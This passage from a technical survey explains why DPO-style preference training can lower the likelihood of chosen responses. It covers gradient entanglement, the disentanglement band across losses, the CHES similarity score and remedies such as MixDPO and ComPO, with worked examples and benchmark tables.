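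IPO, a relative of DPO, has a finite target margin of 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. Asadi and colleagues show that it amounts to a soft label combined with a squared loss. Tajwar and colleagues used IPO in their toy problem, and both responses still became less likely when there were many prompts. DPO's lack of a finite target margin may deepen a fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but such a fall can happen without it.

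### Solutions that lower both responses

Since the loss fixes only a ratio, many different models can minimise it. Pipano and colleagues prove two lemmas about what some of those models look like. The lemmas start from the objective that DPO is meant to solve, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average is over responses written by the trained model. The KL divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the previous section. With t(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it can be written as

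KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) × t(y) ln t(y)

At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. The marginal value of probability, r(y) − β × (ln t(y) + 1), must therefore be the same for the chosen and the rejected response, where r(y) is the reward. Setting the two values equal gives

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β × margin

and putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss.

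This derivation uses only the penalty terms for the chosen and rejected responses. This gives the first lemma, that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset for a given prompt leads to the same loss. The DPO loss is therefore equally consistent with an objective that keeps the model near the reference on every possible response and one that does so on perhaps two responses per prompt.

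The second lemma describes the solutions to the restricted problem. The function t ln t is zero at t = 1, where the model agrees with the reference, but its minimum is at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The full penalty still can't drop below zero, because it sums over all responses and taking probability from one response raises t for another. The restricted problem doesn't penalize moving probability to a response outside the dataset.

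Suppose a response in the dataset has more than 1/e of its reference probability (t > 1/e), and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Reducing t to 1/e and moving the excess probability to the outside response lowers the penalty without lowering the average reward, so the original model wasn't optimal. Both the chosen and the rejected response therefore have at most 1/e of their reference probabilities in every optimal solution. In the worked example, the chosen response would end up with a probability of 0.15 or less.

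The cut can be much deeper than that. If the outside responses keep some probability, the exact solution for a response in the dataset is

t(y) = exp((r(y) − r_best) / β − 1)

where r_best is the highest reward outside the dataset. With β at 0.1, a chosen response whose reward is 0.5 below r_best keeps only 0.25% of its reference probability. Asadi and colleagues had already obtained such a result for DPO. Pipano and colleagues extend it to a wider family of penalties, and use it to design an alternative loss, SquaredPO, whose penalty has its minimum at t = 1.

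The assumption about outside rewards is mild, as Pipano and colleagues point out. A dataset usually has two responses to a prompt, and among all other possible texts there is almost certainly one at least as good as the chosen response. The lemmas show that the DPO loss is compatible with an objective whose solutions displace the chosen response. But the loss is equally compatible with the original objective, whose solution may make that response more likely, and the lemmas don't determine which kind of solution training approaches. Pipano and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their results concern optimal solutions and not the path an optimiser takes. In six of the eight Baichuan2 runs, the chosen response became more likely, so the bound of 1/e clearly does not predict the result of an ordinary one-epoch run.

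### An idealised case where the push stops

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses single training steps instead of final solutions. Its main theorem, which compares a response's true chance of winning with the chance implied by the current model, also gives the size of the change. For a small step,

change in implicit reward ≈ 2 × step size × (true chance − implied chance) × frequency × squared gradient

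where the frequency is how often the response appears in the data, and the gradient is that of its implicit reward. The push now has an end. A response that truly wins one comparison in 11 loses likelihood only until the model implies the same chance, and then the update is zero.

This requires enough comparisons to reveal the true chance. The paper also proves a version for finite datasets, which replaces the true chance with the share of comparisons that a response has won. If every response appears in just one pair, that share is 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. The implied chance always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so according to this version, each step should raise the likelihood of every chosen response and lower that of every rejected one, without end, and likelihood displacement should never occur.

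The training curves contradict this because the proof treats each response as if it had its own parameters. It multiplies each response's error by the square of that response's own gradient and leaves out the gradients of all other responses. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so a training step that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

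An experiment in the same paper shows the effect of this omission. For each of 64 prompts, the researchers collected a chosen response, a rejected response, a paraphrase of the chosen one and an unrelated response. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the theorem predicts. The paraphrase also became more likely, although it appeared in no training pair, while the likelihood of the unrelated response hardly changed. When the researchers took one step on all pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to interference between pairs with related meanings.

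## How pushing down the rejected response pulls down the chosen one

Interference also occurs within a single pair, because the chosen and rejected responses depend on the same parameters. Yuan and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for one DPO step. They call it gradient entanglement because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient.

### The change after one step

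Write g⁺ for ∇ln p, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, and g⁻ for ∇ln q, that of the rejected one. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so a step with learning rate η changes them by

η × w × (g⁺ − g⁻)

A small change in the parameters alters a log-probability by roughly the inner product of that change with the log-probability's own gradient. For the two responses, this gives

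change in ln p ≈ ηw × (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in ln q ≈ ηw × (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, or its inner product with itself. In the first line, ‖g⁺‖² comes from pushing the chosen response up, and −g⁺·g⁻ is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the inner product is zero, neither push affects the other response. If it is positive, pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, and pushing the chosen response up also raises the rejected one.

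Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin:

change in margin ≈ ηw × (‖g⁺‖² − 2 g⁺·g⁻ + ‖g⁻‖²) = ηw × ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the margin never shrinks, whichever way the two log-probabilities move. That leaves three outcomes:

| Inner product g⁺·g⁻ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
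| Larger than ‖g⁺‖², smaller than ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than ‖g⁻‖², smaller than ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The remaining combination, in which the chosen response falls and the rejected one rises, would shrink the margin.

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected response's in proportion to 5 − 9 = −4. Both fall, and the margin grows by 3. If we swap the two lengths, the changes are +4 and +1, so both responses become more likely and the margin again grows by 3.

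Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the gradients' directions agree, from −1 to 1. Here it is 5/(2 × 3), or 0.83. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the cosine exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, which is 0.67 in this example. Because the cosine can't exceed 1, this can happen only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, however similar their directions.

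Yuan and colleagues report that in their experiments, the rejected response's gradient often had a larger norm than the chosen response's. SFT on the chosen responses probably contributes to this by shrinking their gradients, which would also help explain why their likelihood falls further during DPO after more SFT.

### Why shared tokens matter

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is therefore the sum of the inner products between each chosen token's gradient and each rejected token's gradient. If both responses have 100 tokens, this sum has 10,000 terms, some positive and some negative.

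When each response is a single token, the two tokens compete for the same probability, and the inner product tends to be negative. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model in which only the unembedding matrix is trained and the next token is equally likely to be any of M tokens. The inner product is then −‖h‖²/M, where h is the hidden embedding, and both squared lengths are ‖h‖² × (M − 1)/M. With M = 10, these are −0.1 and 0.9 times ‖h‖², so the chosen token becomes more likely and the rejected token less likely. The proof keeps h fixed, so it does not rule out the drops in the chosen response's probability that Razin and colleagues saw with one-token responses.

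Longer responses usually share some tokens, whose effect depends on their position. Shared tokens before the first difference also have the same context, so their gradients are identical. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that these gradients cancel in g⁺ − g⁻, so DPO doesn't directly raise or lower the probabilities of these tokens. Their probabilities can still change, because the gradients of later tokens update parameters that the earlier ones also use. In the one-layer model above, if the responses differ only in their last token, that token adds an amount proportional to ‖h‖² to the chosen response's log-probability. The chosen response still becomes less likely if the log-probability of the shared beginning falls by more than this amount. If it rises by more than this amount, both responses become more likely.

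After the responses first differ, a token they share has a different context in each, so its gradients no longer cancel. Suppose the model gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected one, and a single alternative has the remaining probability. The gradient of the shared word's log-probability with respect to the two logits is (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. Both gradients point the same way, but the rejected one, which DPO subtracts, is four times as large, so the shared word's log-probability falls in both responses.

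The table also includes the word on which the responses differ. The chosen word has a probability of 0.40, the rejected word has 0.10, and the remaining 0.50 is spread thinly over many other words. The last row combines this differing word with 20 shared words. Changes are in units of ηw.

| | ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | g⁺·g⁻ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing word | 0.37 | 0.97 | −0.33 | +0.70 | −1.30 |
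| One shared word after it | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Differing word and 20 shared words | 0.77 | 7.37 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −6.10 |

The inner product is positive for the whole response, although it is negative for the one word that differs. With these numbers, 12 shared words are enough to cancel the differing word's gain. A longer shared ending makes the chosen response's likelihood fall further.

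This arithmetic follows a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, which makes two assumptions. First, it assumes that a change to the logits in one context carries over fully to the same position in the other context. In a real model, the change would presumably carry over only in part, depending on how similar the model's internal representations of the two contexts are. Second, it assumes that the shared words are more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. If they were less likely after the chosen word, both responses would gain probability from them.

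### Measurements on real text

To test these predictions, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". In the others, every label was followed by the same ending, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response became more likely in the one-word dataset but less likely when an ending was added, and it fell further with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses was negative for one-word responses, positive with the short ending, and higher with the longer one. Token by token, the inner product of the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while the gradients for some identical tokens had cosines close to 1.

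The results came out in the predicted order, but the condition failed this test. In the versions with an ending, the inner product never exceeded the chosen gradient's squared length, so the formula predicted that the chosen response would become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation is too loose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared words worsen the fall, but weaker evidence that the single-pair formula explains it.

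In ordinary preference data, a few very common tokens make up much of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that 69 token types in HH-RLHF, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap. In a second dataset, built from UltraFeedback prompts, 52 types made up 37.6% of tokens and 49.0% of the overlap. Most of these types were words such as "the" and "and", punctuation and formatting marks.

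These tokens carry little information about which response is better. When Saini and colleagues gave a separately trained reward model only the frequent tokens of each HH-RLHF response, its rankings agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance. With only the remaining tokens, agreement was 61.4%. They also computed the gradients of both responses at several points during DPO training. Leaving out the frequent tokens' terms lowered the average cosine between the two gradients at every point. A lower cosine makes a fall in the chosen response's likelihood less likely, but doesn't rule it out, since the lengths of the gradients also matter.

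Counts of shared tokens can mislead because tokens contribute very unequally to the gradient. Using Llama 3 8B, *ConfPO* (2025) measured the norm of each token's gradient in ten sampled responses of each kind (chosen and rejected). Most norms were small and a few were very large, so a handful of tokens can dominate the gradient of a whole response. Commas that the model predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to the gradient, even when both responses contain many of them.

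In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) used Olmo 3 7B to score every rejected token in about 209,000 pairs by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the chosen response. A positive score means that pushing the token down would also tend to make the chosen response less likely, and a negative score means that it would tend to make it more likely. The scores approximate the terms of g⁺·g⁻, because the chosen tokens' gradients were rescaled to keep a few surprising tokens from dominating. The method then reduces the penalties on rejected tokens according to these scores. In the paper's examples, the strongest remaining penalties fell on tokens where the rejected response departs from the chosen one, and correct content got weaker ones. Training this way gave better benchmark results than random or uniform reductions of the same average size, so it matters which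 rejected tokens DPO pushes down as well as how hard it pushes them.

### Other losses and the disentanglement band

DPO gives the two gradients the same weight, w, but other losses need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied ranking accuracy, apply the same analysis to any loss that depends on the model only through ln p and ln q. By the chain rule, a gradient step on such a loss changes the parameters by

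η × (d⁺ × g⁺ − d⁻ × g⁻)

where d⁺ is how fast the loss falls as ln p rises, and d⁻ is how fast it rises as ln q rises. They call this the incentive-score decomposition. The weights d⁺ and d⁻ are the incentives, and "score" is the statistician's name for the gradient of a log-probability. For a given model and pair, all such losses combine the same two directions and differ only in the two weights.

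The changes in log-probability become

change in ln p ≈ η × (d⁺ × ‖g⁺‖² − d⁻ × g⁺·g⁻)

change in ln q ≈ η × (d⁺ × g⁺·g⁻ − d⁻ × ‖g⁻‖²)

Assume that both weights and the inner product are positive, and write r for the ratio d⁺/d⁻. The chosen response does not fall if r is at least g⁺·g⁻/‖g⁺‖². The rejected response does not rise if r is at most ‖g⁻‖²/g⁺·g⁻. Together, these conditions define a range that Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band:

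g⁺·g⁻ / ‖g⁺‖² ≤ r ≤ ‖g⁻‖² / g⁺·g⁻

In the example with squared lengths 4 and 9 and inner product 5, the band runs from 5/4 = 1.25 to 9/5 = 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so both responses fall. At a ratio of 1.5 (d⁺ = 1.5 and d⁻ = 1), the chosen response would rise and the rejected one would fall, with changes proportional to +1 and −1.5. At a ratio of 2, both would rise, with changes proportional to +3 and +1.

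With unequal weights, the margin can also shrink. In the example, the change in the margin is proportional to 4 − r when d⁻ is 1. A ratio of 5 would raise the chosen response by 15 and the rejected one by 16, undoing some of the preference that training is meant to teach.

The upper end of the band is 1/cosine² times the lower end, or 1.44 times in the example, so the band's relative width depends only on the cosine. At a cosine of 0.99, the upper end is only 2% above the lower one, and almost no choice of weights makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive ratio works. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the band is ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, which is 1.5 here. Remedies that normalise or recalibrate the two gradients are meant to bring the ratio to this value.

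The table gives the weights for DPO and four alternatives. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, n⁺ for the chosen response and n⁻ for the rejected one. CPO adds an NLL term with weight λ. KTO scores each response separately, so it can also use unpaired responses.

| Loss | Chosen weight d⁺ | Rejected weight d⁻ | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | w | w | 1 |
| IPO | 2 × (target margin − margin) | The same | 1 |
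| SimPO | k/n⁺ | k/n⁻ | n⁻/n⁺ |
| CPO | v + λ | v | 1 + λ/v |
| KTO (simplified) | λ⁺ × σ′(chosen log-ratio) | λ⁻ × σ′(rejected log-ratio) | Varies |

Here k and v are positive factors that shrink as the gap between the responses grows, and σ′(z) = σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). The KTO entry leaves out β and a baseline that the full loss subtracts from each log-ratio.

IPO has the same ratio as DPO, so it moves the parameters in the same direction when the margin is below its target. Some IPO implementations average log-probabilities over the response's length, as Yuan and colleagues note, which gives them SimPO's ratio instead. SimPO would fall within the example's band only if the rejected response were between 25% and 80% longer than the chosen one. But length also affects the gradients, so changing it would shift the band as well.

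CPO's ratio is always above 1 and grows during training, because v shrinks and λ doesn't. Since v = β × σ(−β × (ln p − ln q)) is always less than β, the ratio exceeds 11 if β is 0.1 and λ is 1. KTO's ratio starts at λ⁺/λ⁻ and changes with the responses' log-ratios. If λ⁺ and λ⁻ are equal, the ratio is 4.9 at the log-ratios from the report's first worked example, −0.69 and −3.00. By then, KTO has largely stopped pushing the rejected response down, while DPO still weights both responses equally.

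Chen and colleagues tracked the band during training on Pythia, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The cosine was typically positive. On the Pythia models, DPO and IPO were often below the band, and both responses became less likely. DPO's ratio never changes, so the band itself had moved above 1. CPO tended to reach or exceed the upper edge, and both responses became more likely. Its cosine was low and its band therefore wide, but a wide band doesn't help if the weights are far outside it. On Qwen2.5 7B the pattern was milder, and the likelihood of the chosen response declined gradually under DPO.

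A loss with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses can still have a weight ratio outside the band, as DDRO visibly did on Pythia 2.8B. The weight ratio and the gradients at that point in training were a better guide to what happened than the type of loss.

### What a single-pair calculation leaves out

The formulas keep only the part of the change that is proportional to the learning rate. *Stable Preference Optimization* defends this by estimating that, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a gradient of length about 1, the neglected terms are around 10⁻¹⁰, while the terms kept are around 10⁻⁵. The estimate leaves out the curvature of the log-probability, which multiplies the neglected terms and may be large. The approximation is least reliable near the edge of the band, where the two terms that determine the chosen response's change nearly cancel.

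The band applies to a single training step, because the gradients change with every step. A chosen response's likelihood can fall early in training and recover later, or the reverse. In one Mistral 7B run, Chen and colleagues adjusted CPO's weights to keep the ratio largely inside the band, yet the likelihoods of both responses still fell for short intervals. They note that the ratio also fluctuates with the examples in each batch and the optimiser. Adam, for instance, gives every parameter its own step size, so the parameters don't move exactly along g⁺ − g⁻, and the inner products in the formulas would have to weight each parameter accordingly.

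The largest omission is probably the other pairs. A training step usually averages the gradients of many pairs, so the chosen response in pair i changes by

change in ln p_i ≈ (η/B) × Σ_j w_j × g_i⁺·(g_j⁺ − g_j⁻)

where B is the number of pairs in the batch and the sum runs over all of them. The single-pair formula covers only the term with j = i, which is one of 128 at the batch size that Dutulescu and colleagues used. Their method partly allows for the rest. It also compares each rejected token with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset, because pushing that token down can harm the answers to other prompts.

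Interference between pairs may also explain why the condition failed in the GPT-2 experiment. "Negative sentiment" was the rejected response for cheerful tweets and the chosen one for gloomy tweets, so a training step on one pair could work directly against another pair. The 64-prompt experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* is consistent with this, since many chosen responses became less likely only when training used all the pairs at once.

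## Similarity between the two responses as a cause

### Edit distance

Responses that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients, so researchers suspected early on that similar pairs cause displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) measured similarity by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's group showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance can make the chosen response less likely. The GPT-2 sentiment experiment fits this idea, since identical endings made the fall in likelihood worse.

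Edit distance measures differences in text rather than meaning. "The mushroom is edible" and "The mushroom is inedible" differ by two letters but have opposite meanings, while "No" and "Never" differ in most of their letters but mean nearly the same thing. Edit distance is also the same for every model, although two models may represent the same pair of responses quite differently. Razin and colleagues instead derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings.

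### One-token responses

In a real network, the hidden embeddings of all texts depend on the same parameters. Razin and colleagues simplify this by giving each prompt, and each prompt followed by part of a response, its own embedding vector h, which training can change without affecting the others. These vectors and the unembedding matrix W are the only parameters. This simplification, known as the unconstrained features model, keeps the network's last step exact and ignores everything before it. The analysis also assumes very small training steps.

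If each response is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden state h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. This changes the logit of any token z in proportion to W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻). Under the softmax, a token becomes more likely only if its logit change exceeds the probability-weighted average change over all tokens. The chosen token can therefore become less likely even if its logit rises.

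The step also changes W, adding a multiple of h to W⁺ and subtracting the same multiple from W⁻. With p, q and w defined as before, the exact form of Razin and colleagues' first theorem combines the two effects:

rate of change of ln p = w × [(1 − p)‖W⁺‖² + q‖W⁻‖² + (1 − p + q)‖h‖² − (1 − p + q) W⁺·W⁻ − Σ_z P(z) W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻)]

where the sum runs over all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones. The terms with squared lengths can't be negative, so only the other two can make the chosen token less likely. The product W⁺·W⁻ measures how much the two unembeddings overlap. The sum measures how strongly the step raises the logits of other tokens, and likely tokens count for more.

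Suppose the chosen token starts with probability 0.40 and the rejected token with 0.10, as before, and a single third token has the remaining 0.50. Unembeddings of (4, 2) for the chosen token, (4, 0) for the rejected token and (−4, 6) for the third token produce these probabilities when h is about (0.32, 0.69). The chosen and rejected unembeddings are very similar, with an inner product of 16.

| Token | Probability | Change in logit from moving h | Change in log-probability from moving h | Total change, including W |
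|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.40 | +4 | −3.6 | −3.2 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0 | −7.6 | −8.4 |
| Third token | 0.50 | +12 | +4.4 | +4.2 |

All changes are in units of w times the step size. Moving h along W⁺ alone would raise the chosen token's logit by 20 and lower the third token's by 4. Subtracting W⁻ cancels most of the chosen token's gain and turns the third token's loss into a gain of 12. The average logit then rises by 7.6, which is more than the chosen token's logit rises, so the chosen token becomes less likely.

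If h were fixed, only W would change, and the chosen token's log-probability would rise by 0.4. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that training on one pair of one-token responses with h fixed can never make the chosen token less likely. The drops in probability they observed with such pairs must therefore involve changes in the hidden embeddings.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, the unembedding terms in the formula apply to the first token on which the two responses differ. After that token, the model predicts the two responses from different hidden embeddings. The simplified model treats these embeddings as separate parameters, so from then on the two responses share only W.

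The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to W has one term for each token. Each term is the product of two vectors, the hidden embedding from which the model predicts that token and the prediction error. The prediction error is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, equal to 1 minus the predicted probability for the token that actually comes next and to minus the predicted probability for every other token. The inner product of two such terms is the inner product of their errors times the inner product of their hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues' theorem for longer responses therefore adds these sums inside the square brackets:

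Σ α⁺_kj × (h⁺_k · h⁺_j) − Σ α⁻_kj × (h⁺_k · h⁻_j)

Here h⁺_k is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the kth token of the chosen response, and h⁻_j is the same for the jth token of the rejected response. The coefficients α are the inner products of the prediction errors and lie between −2 and 2. The two sums are W's contributions to ‖g⁺‖² and g⁺·g⁻ from the previous section.

On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues therefore set all of them to one and reversed the sign, so that a higher value predicts a larger fall. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

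CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ is the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and H⁻ is the sum of the rejected response's. The score is positive when H⁻ extends further in the direction of H⁺ than H⁺ itself does. The condition for displacement in a single training step, g⁺·g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖², has the same form, but CHES needs no gradients. One pass of the model over the data is enough.

Consider a chosen response of two tokens. The model predicts the first from the prompt's hidden embedding, say (1, 0), and the second from (1, 1), so H⁺ is (2, 1) and ‖H⁺‖² is 5. The rejected response starts from the same prompt, so its first hidden embedding is also (1, 0). If its second is (2, 1), then H⁻ is (3, 1), and

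CHES = (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) − 5 = 2

If the second hidden embedding is (1, −1) instead, H⁻ is (2, −1) and the score is 3 − 5 = −2. Training on the first pair should therefore displace the chosen response more than training on the second.

Despite its name, CHES is not an ordinary measure of similarity. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the first pair changes the score from 2 to −3, and two identical responses score 0. The asymmetry makes sense because the direction of the effect also depends on which response has the longer gradient.

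The derivation replaces negative coefficients with positive ones, drops the unembedding terms, and ignores how a real network's shared parameters connect the hidden embeddings of different texts. Because of these simplifications, experiments are needed to determine whether the score is useful.

### The percentile test

Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 randomly sampled pairs from UltraFeedback and all 9,691 pairs in AlpacaFarm's human preference set. From each dataset they took five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and those with the highest scores. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch and recorded how the average log-probability of the subset's chosen responses changed. They tested Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on both datasets, and OLMo-1B on AlpacaFarm only.

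On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's score percentile, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, with no exceptions for either model. Subsets with high scores produced severe falls, while those with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test with two other measures of similarity, normalised edit distance and the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of each response. Neither measure predicted when the chosen responses would become less likely. In almost every subset they became more likely, and the few decreases were small. These results are compatible with the controlled experiments, in which responses differed by only a few edits. Such pairs may be too rare in ordinary preference data for edit distance to explain much.

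Each run had only 16 training steps, with 512 pairs and a batch size of 32, and used a low learning rate. A chosen response's likelihood can rise early in training and fall later, so the test is better evidence about which pairs cause displacement early on than about the likelihoods at the end of a full run.

### Response length

Response length makes the test harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often longer in pairs with high scores, while the chosen response was often longer in pairs with low scores. This happens because hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. Each extra token in the rejected response therefore tends to increase H⁺ · H⁻ and raise the score.

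To correct for this, Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised score, which divides each sum by the number of tokens in the response:

normalised CHES = (H⁺ · H⁻) / (n⁺ × n⁻) − ‖H⁺‖² / (n⁺)²

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The table applies both versions to the toy pairs and adds a longer rejected response, in which every hidden embedding after the first is (1, −1).

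| Rejected response | Tokens | H⁻ | CHES | Normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Less similar | 2 | (2, −1) | −2 | −0.50 |
| Less similar and longer | 6 | (6, −5) | 2 | −0.67 |

The original score can't distinguish the short, similar response from the long, less similar one, while the normalised score can.

The percentile test used the original, unnormalised score, so length may account for part of its success. Ranking the pairs by length difference alone would have been a useful comparison. Length may also contribute to the displacement itself, because a longer rejected response adds more terms to the gradient and may lower the chosen response's likelihood further. Razin and colleagues used the normalised score only to filter data for safety training, so that the filter would not favour pairs of a particular length.

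### Similarity to other pairs

CHES scores each pair separately, but other pairs in the dataset also matter. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues calculate how training on a second prompt affects the chosen token of the first. The effect is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient. If the two pairs have no tokens in common, the coefficient is

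P(second pair's rejected token | first prompt) − P(second pair's chosen token | first prompt)

Suppose the chosen token for the first prompt is "Yes", and the second pair prefers "No" to "Maybe". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.25 after the first prompt and "Maybe" 0.05, the coefficient is −0.20. Training on the second pair then makes "Yes" less likely after the first prompt if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product. All such inner products were positive in a set of 1,000 prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. So two pairs can interfere with each other even if they don't conflict. A direct contradiction, in which one pair's chosen token is the other's rejected token, lowers the coefficient by another 1.

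### What to do with similar pairs

Discarding pairs with high CHES scores is the simplest remedy, and it worked well when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They left open whether it also improves general instruction following. Two papers from 2026 argue that discarding problematic pairs wastes information, but they identify those pairs by other criteria.

| Approach | Pairs it singles out | What it does with them |
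|---|---|---|
| CHES filtering | High similarity of hidden embeddings | Discards them |
| MixDPO | Rating gap below 0.5 | Runs SFT on the chosen response |
| ComPO | Log-probabilities under the reference model within 3 of each other | Tests random changes to the output layer |

These criteria can select quite different pairs. Two answers can have the same rating or log-probability without having similar hidden embeddings. Evidence that pairs with similar ratings or log-probabilities are useful therefore doesn't show that pairs with high CHES scores are useful too.

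#### MixDPO

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Pang and colleagues who trained on GSM8K, propose MixDPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They call a pair difficult when an AI judge gave its two responses similar ratings. In a preliminary experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the results got worse as the rating gap shrank.

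MixDPO first trains with DPO on the easier pairs, starting with those that have the largest rating gaps. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs (out of about 61,000) with a gap below 0.5. SFT doesn't train the model to make the rejected responses less likely, so training on these pairs can't displace their chosen responses.

Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with other remedies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. DPO+NLL adds an NLL term to the loss, DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model, and Cal-DPO also modifies the DPO loss. All results are for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback.

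| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Every remedy except MixDPO, including CHES filtering, did worse than plain DPO. This is the most direct test of CHES filtering on general instruction following. Scoring the dataset for filtering took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for training on all of it. The table compares win rates, not log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether any method prevented displacement. A remedy could keep the chosen responses likely and still produce a model with a lower win rate.

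MixDPO's advantage depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the same Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons with MixDPO and 20.4% with DPO. MixDPO also improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval score for Mistral 7B, from 5.14% to 7.67%, and for Qwen2.5 7B, from 2.38% to 3.45%.

The gain is sensitive to which pairs go to SFT. Raising the threshold for the rating gap from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.48%, and a threshold of 1.5, which sends about half the data to SFT, lowered it to 3.80%, almost back to where the model started. Pang and colleagues also swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth to imitate errors in the ratings, and the win rate fell to 8.72%, slightly below plain DPO. A method that simply recovered useful information from difficult pairs would presumably be less sensitive to the swap.

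Two other results suggest that MixDPO's difficult pairs are not the similar ones in Razin and colleagues' theory. Pang and colleagues measured the distance between the two responses with a separate embedding model and found that pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to be farther apart. They call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault. They also tried choosing the difficult pairs by embedding distance, and the length-controlled win rate was 8.75%, again below plain DPO. That run used a learning rate ten times lower than the main one, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no evidence that MixDPO works because it applies SFT to similar pairs.

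#### Comparison oracles

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes ComPO, which learns from pairs without computing the gradient of a preference loss. The paper calls a pair noisy if the reference model gives its two responses similar log-probabilities, even if the preference label is correct. Training starts with DPO on the clean pairs, and ComPO then runs for 100 steps on noisy ones.

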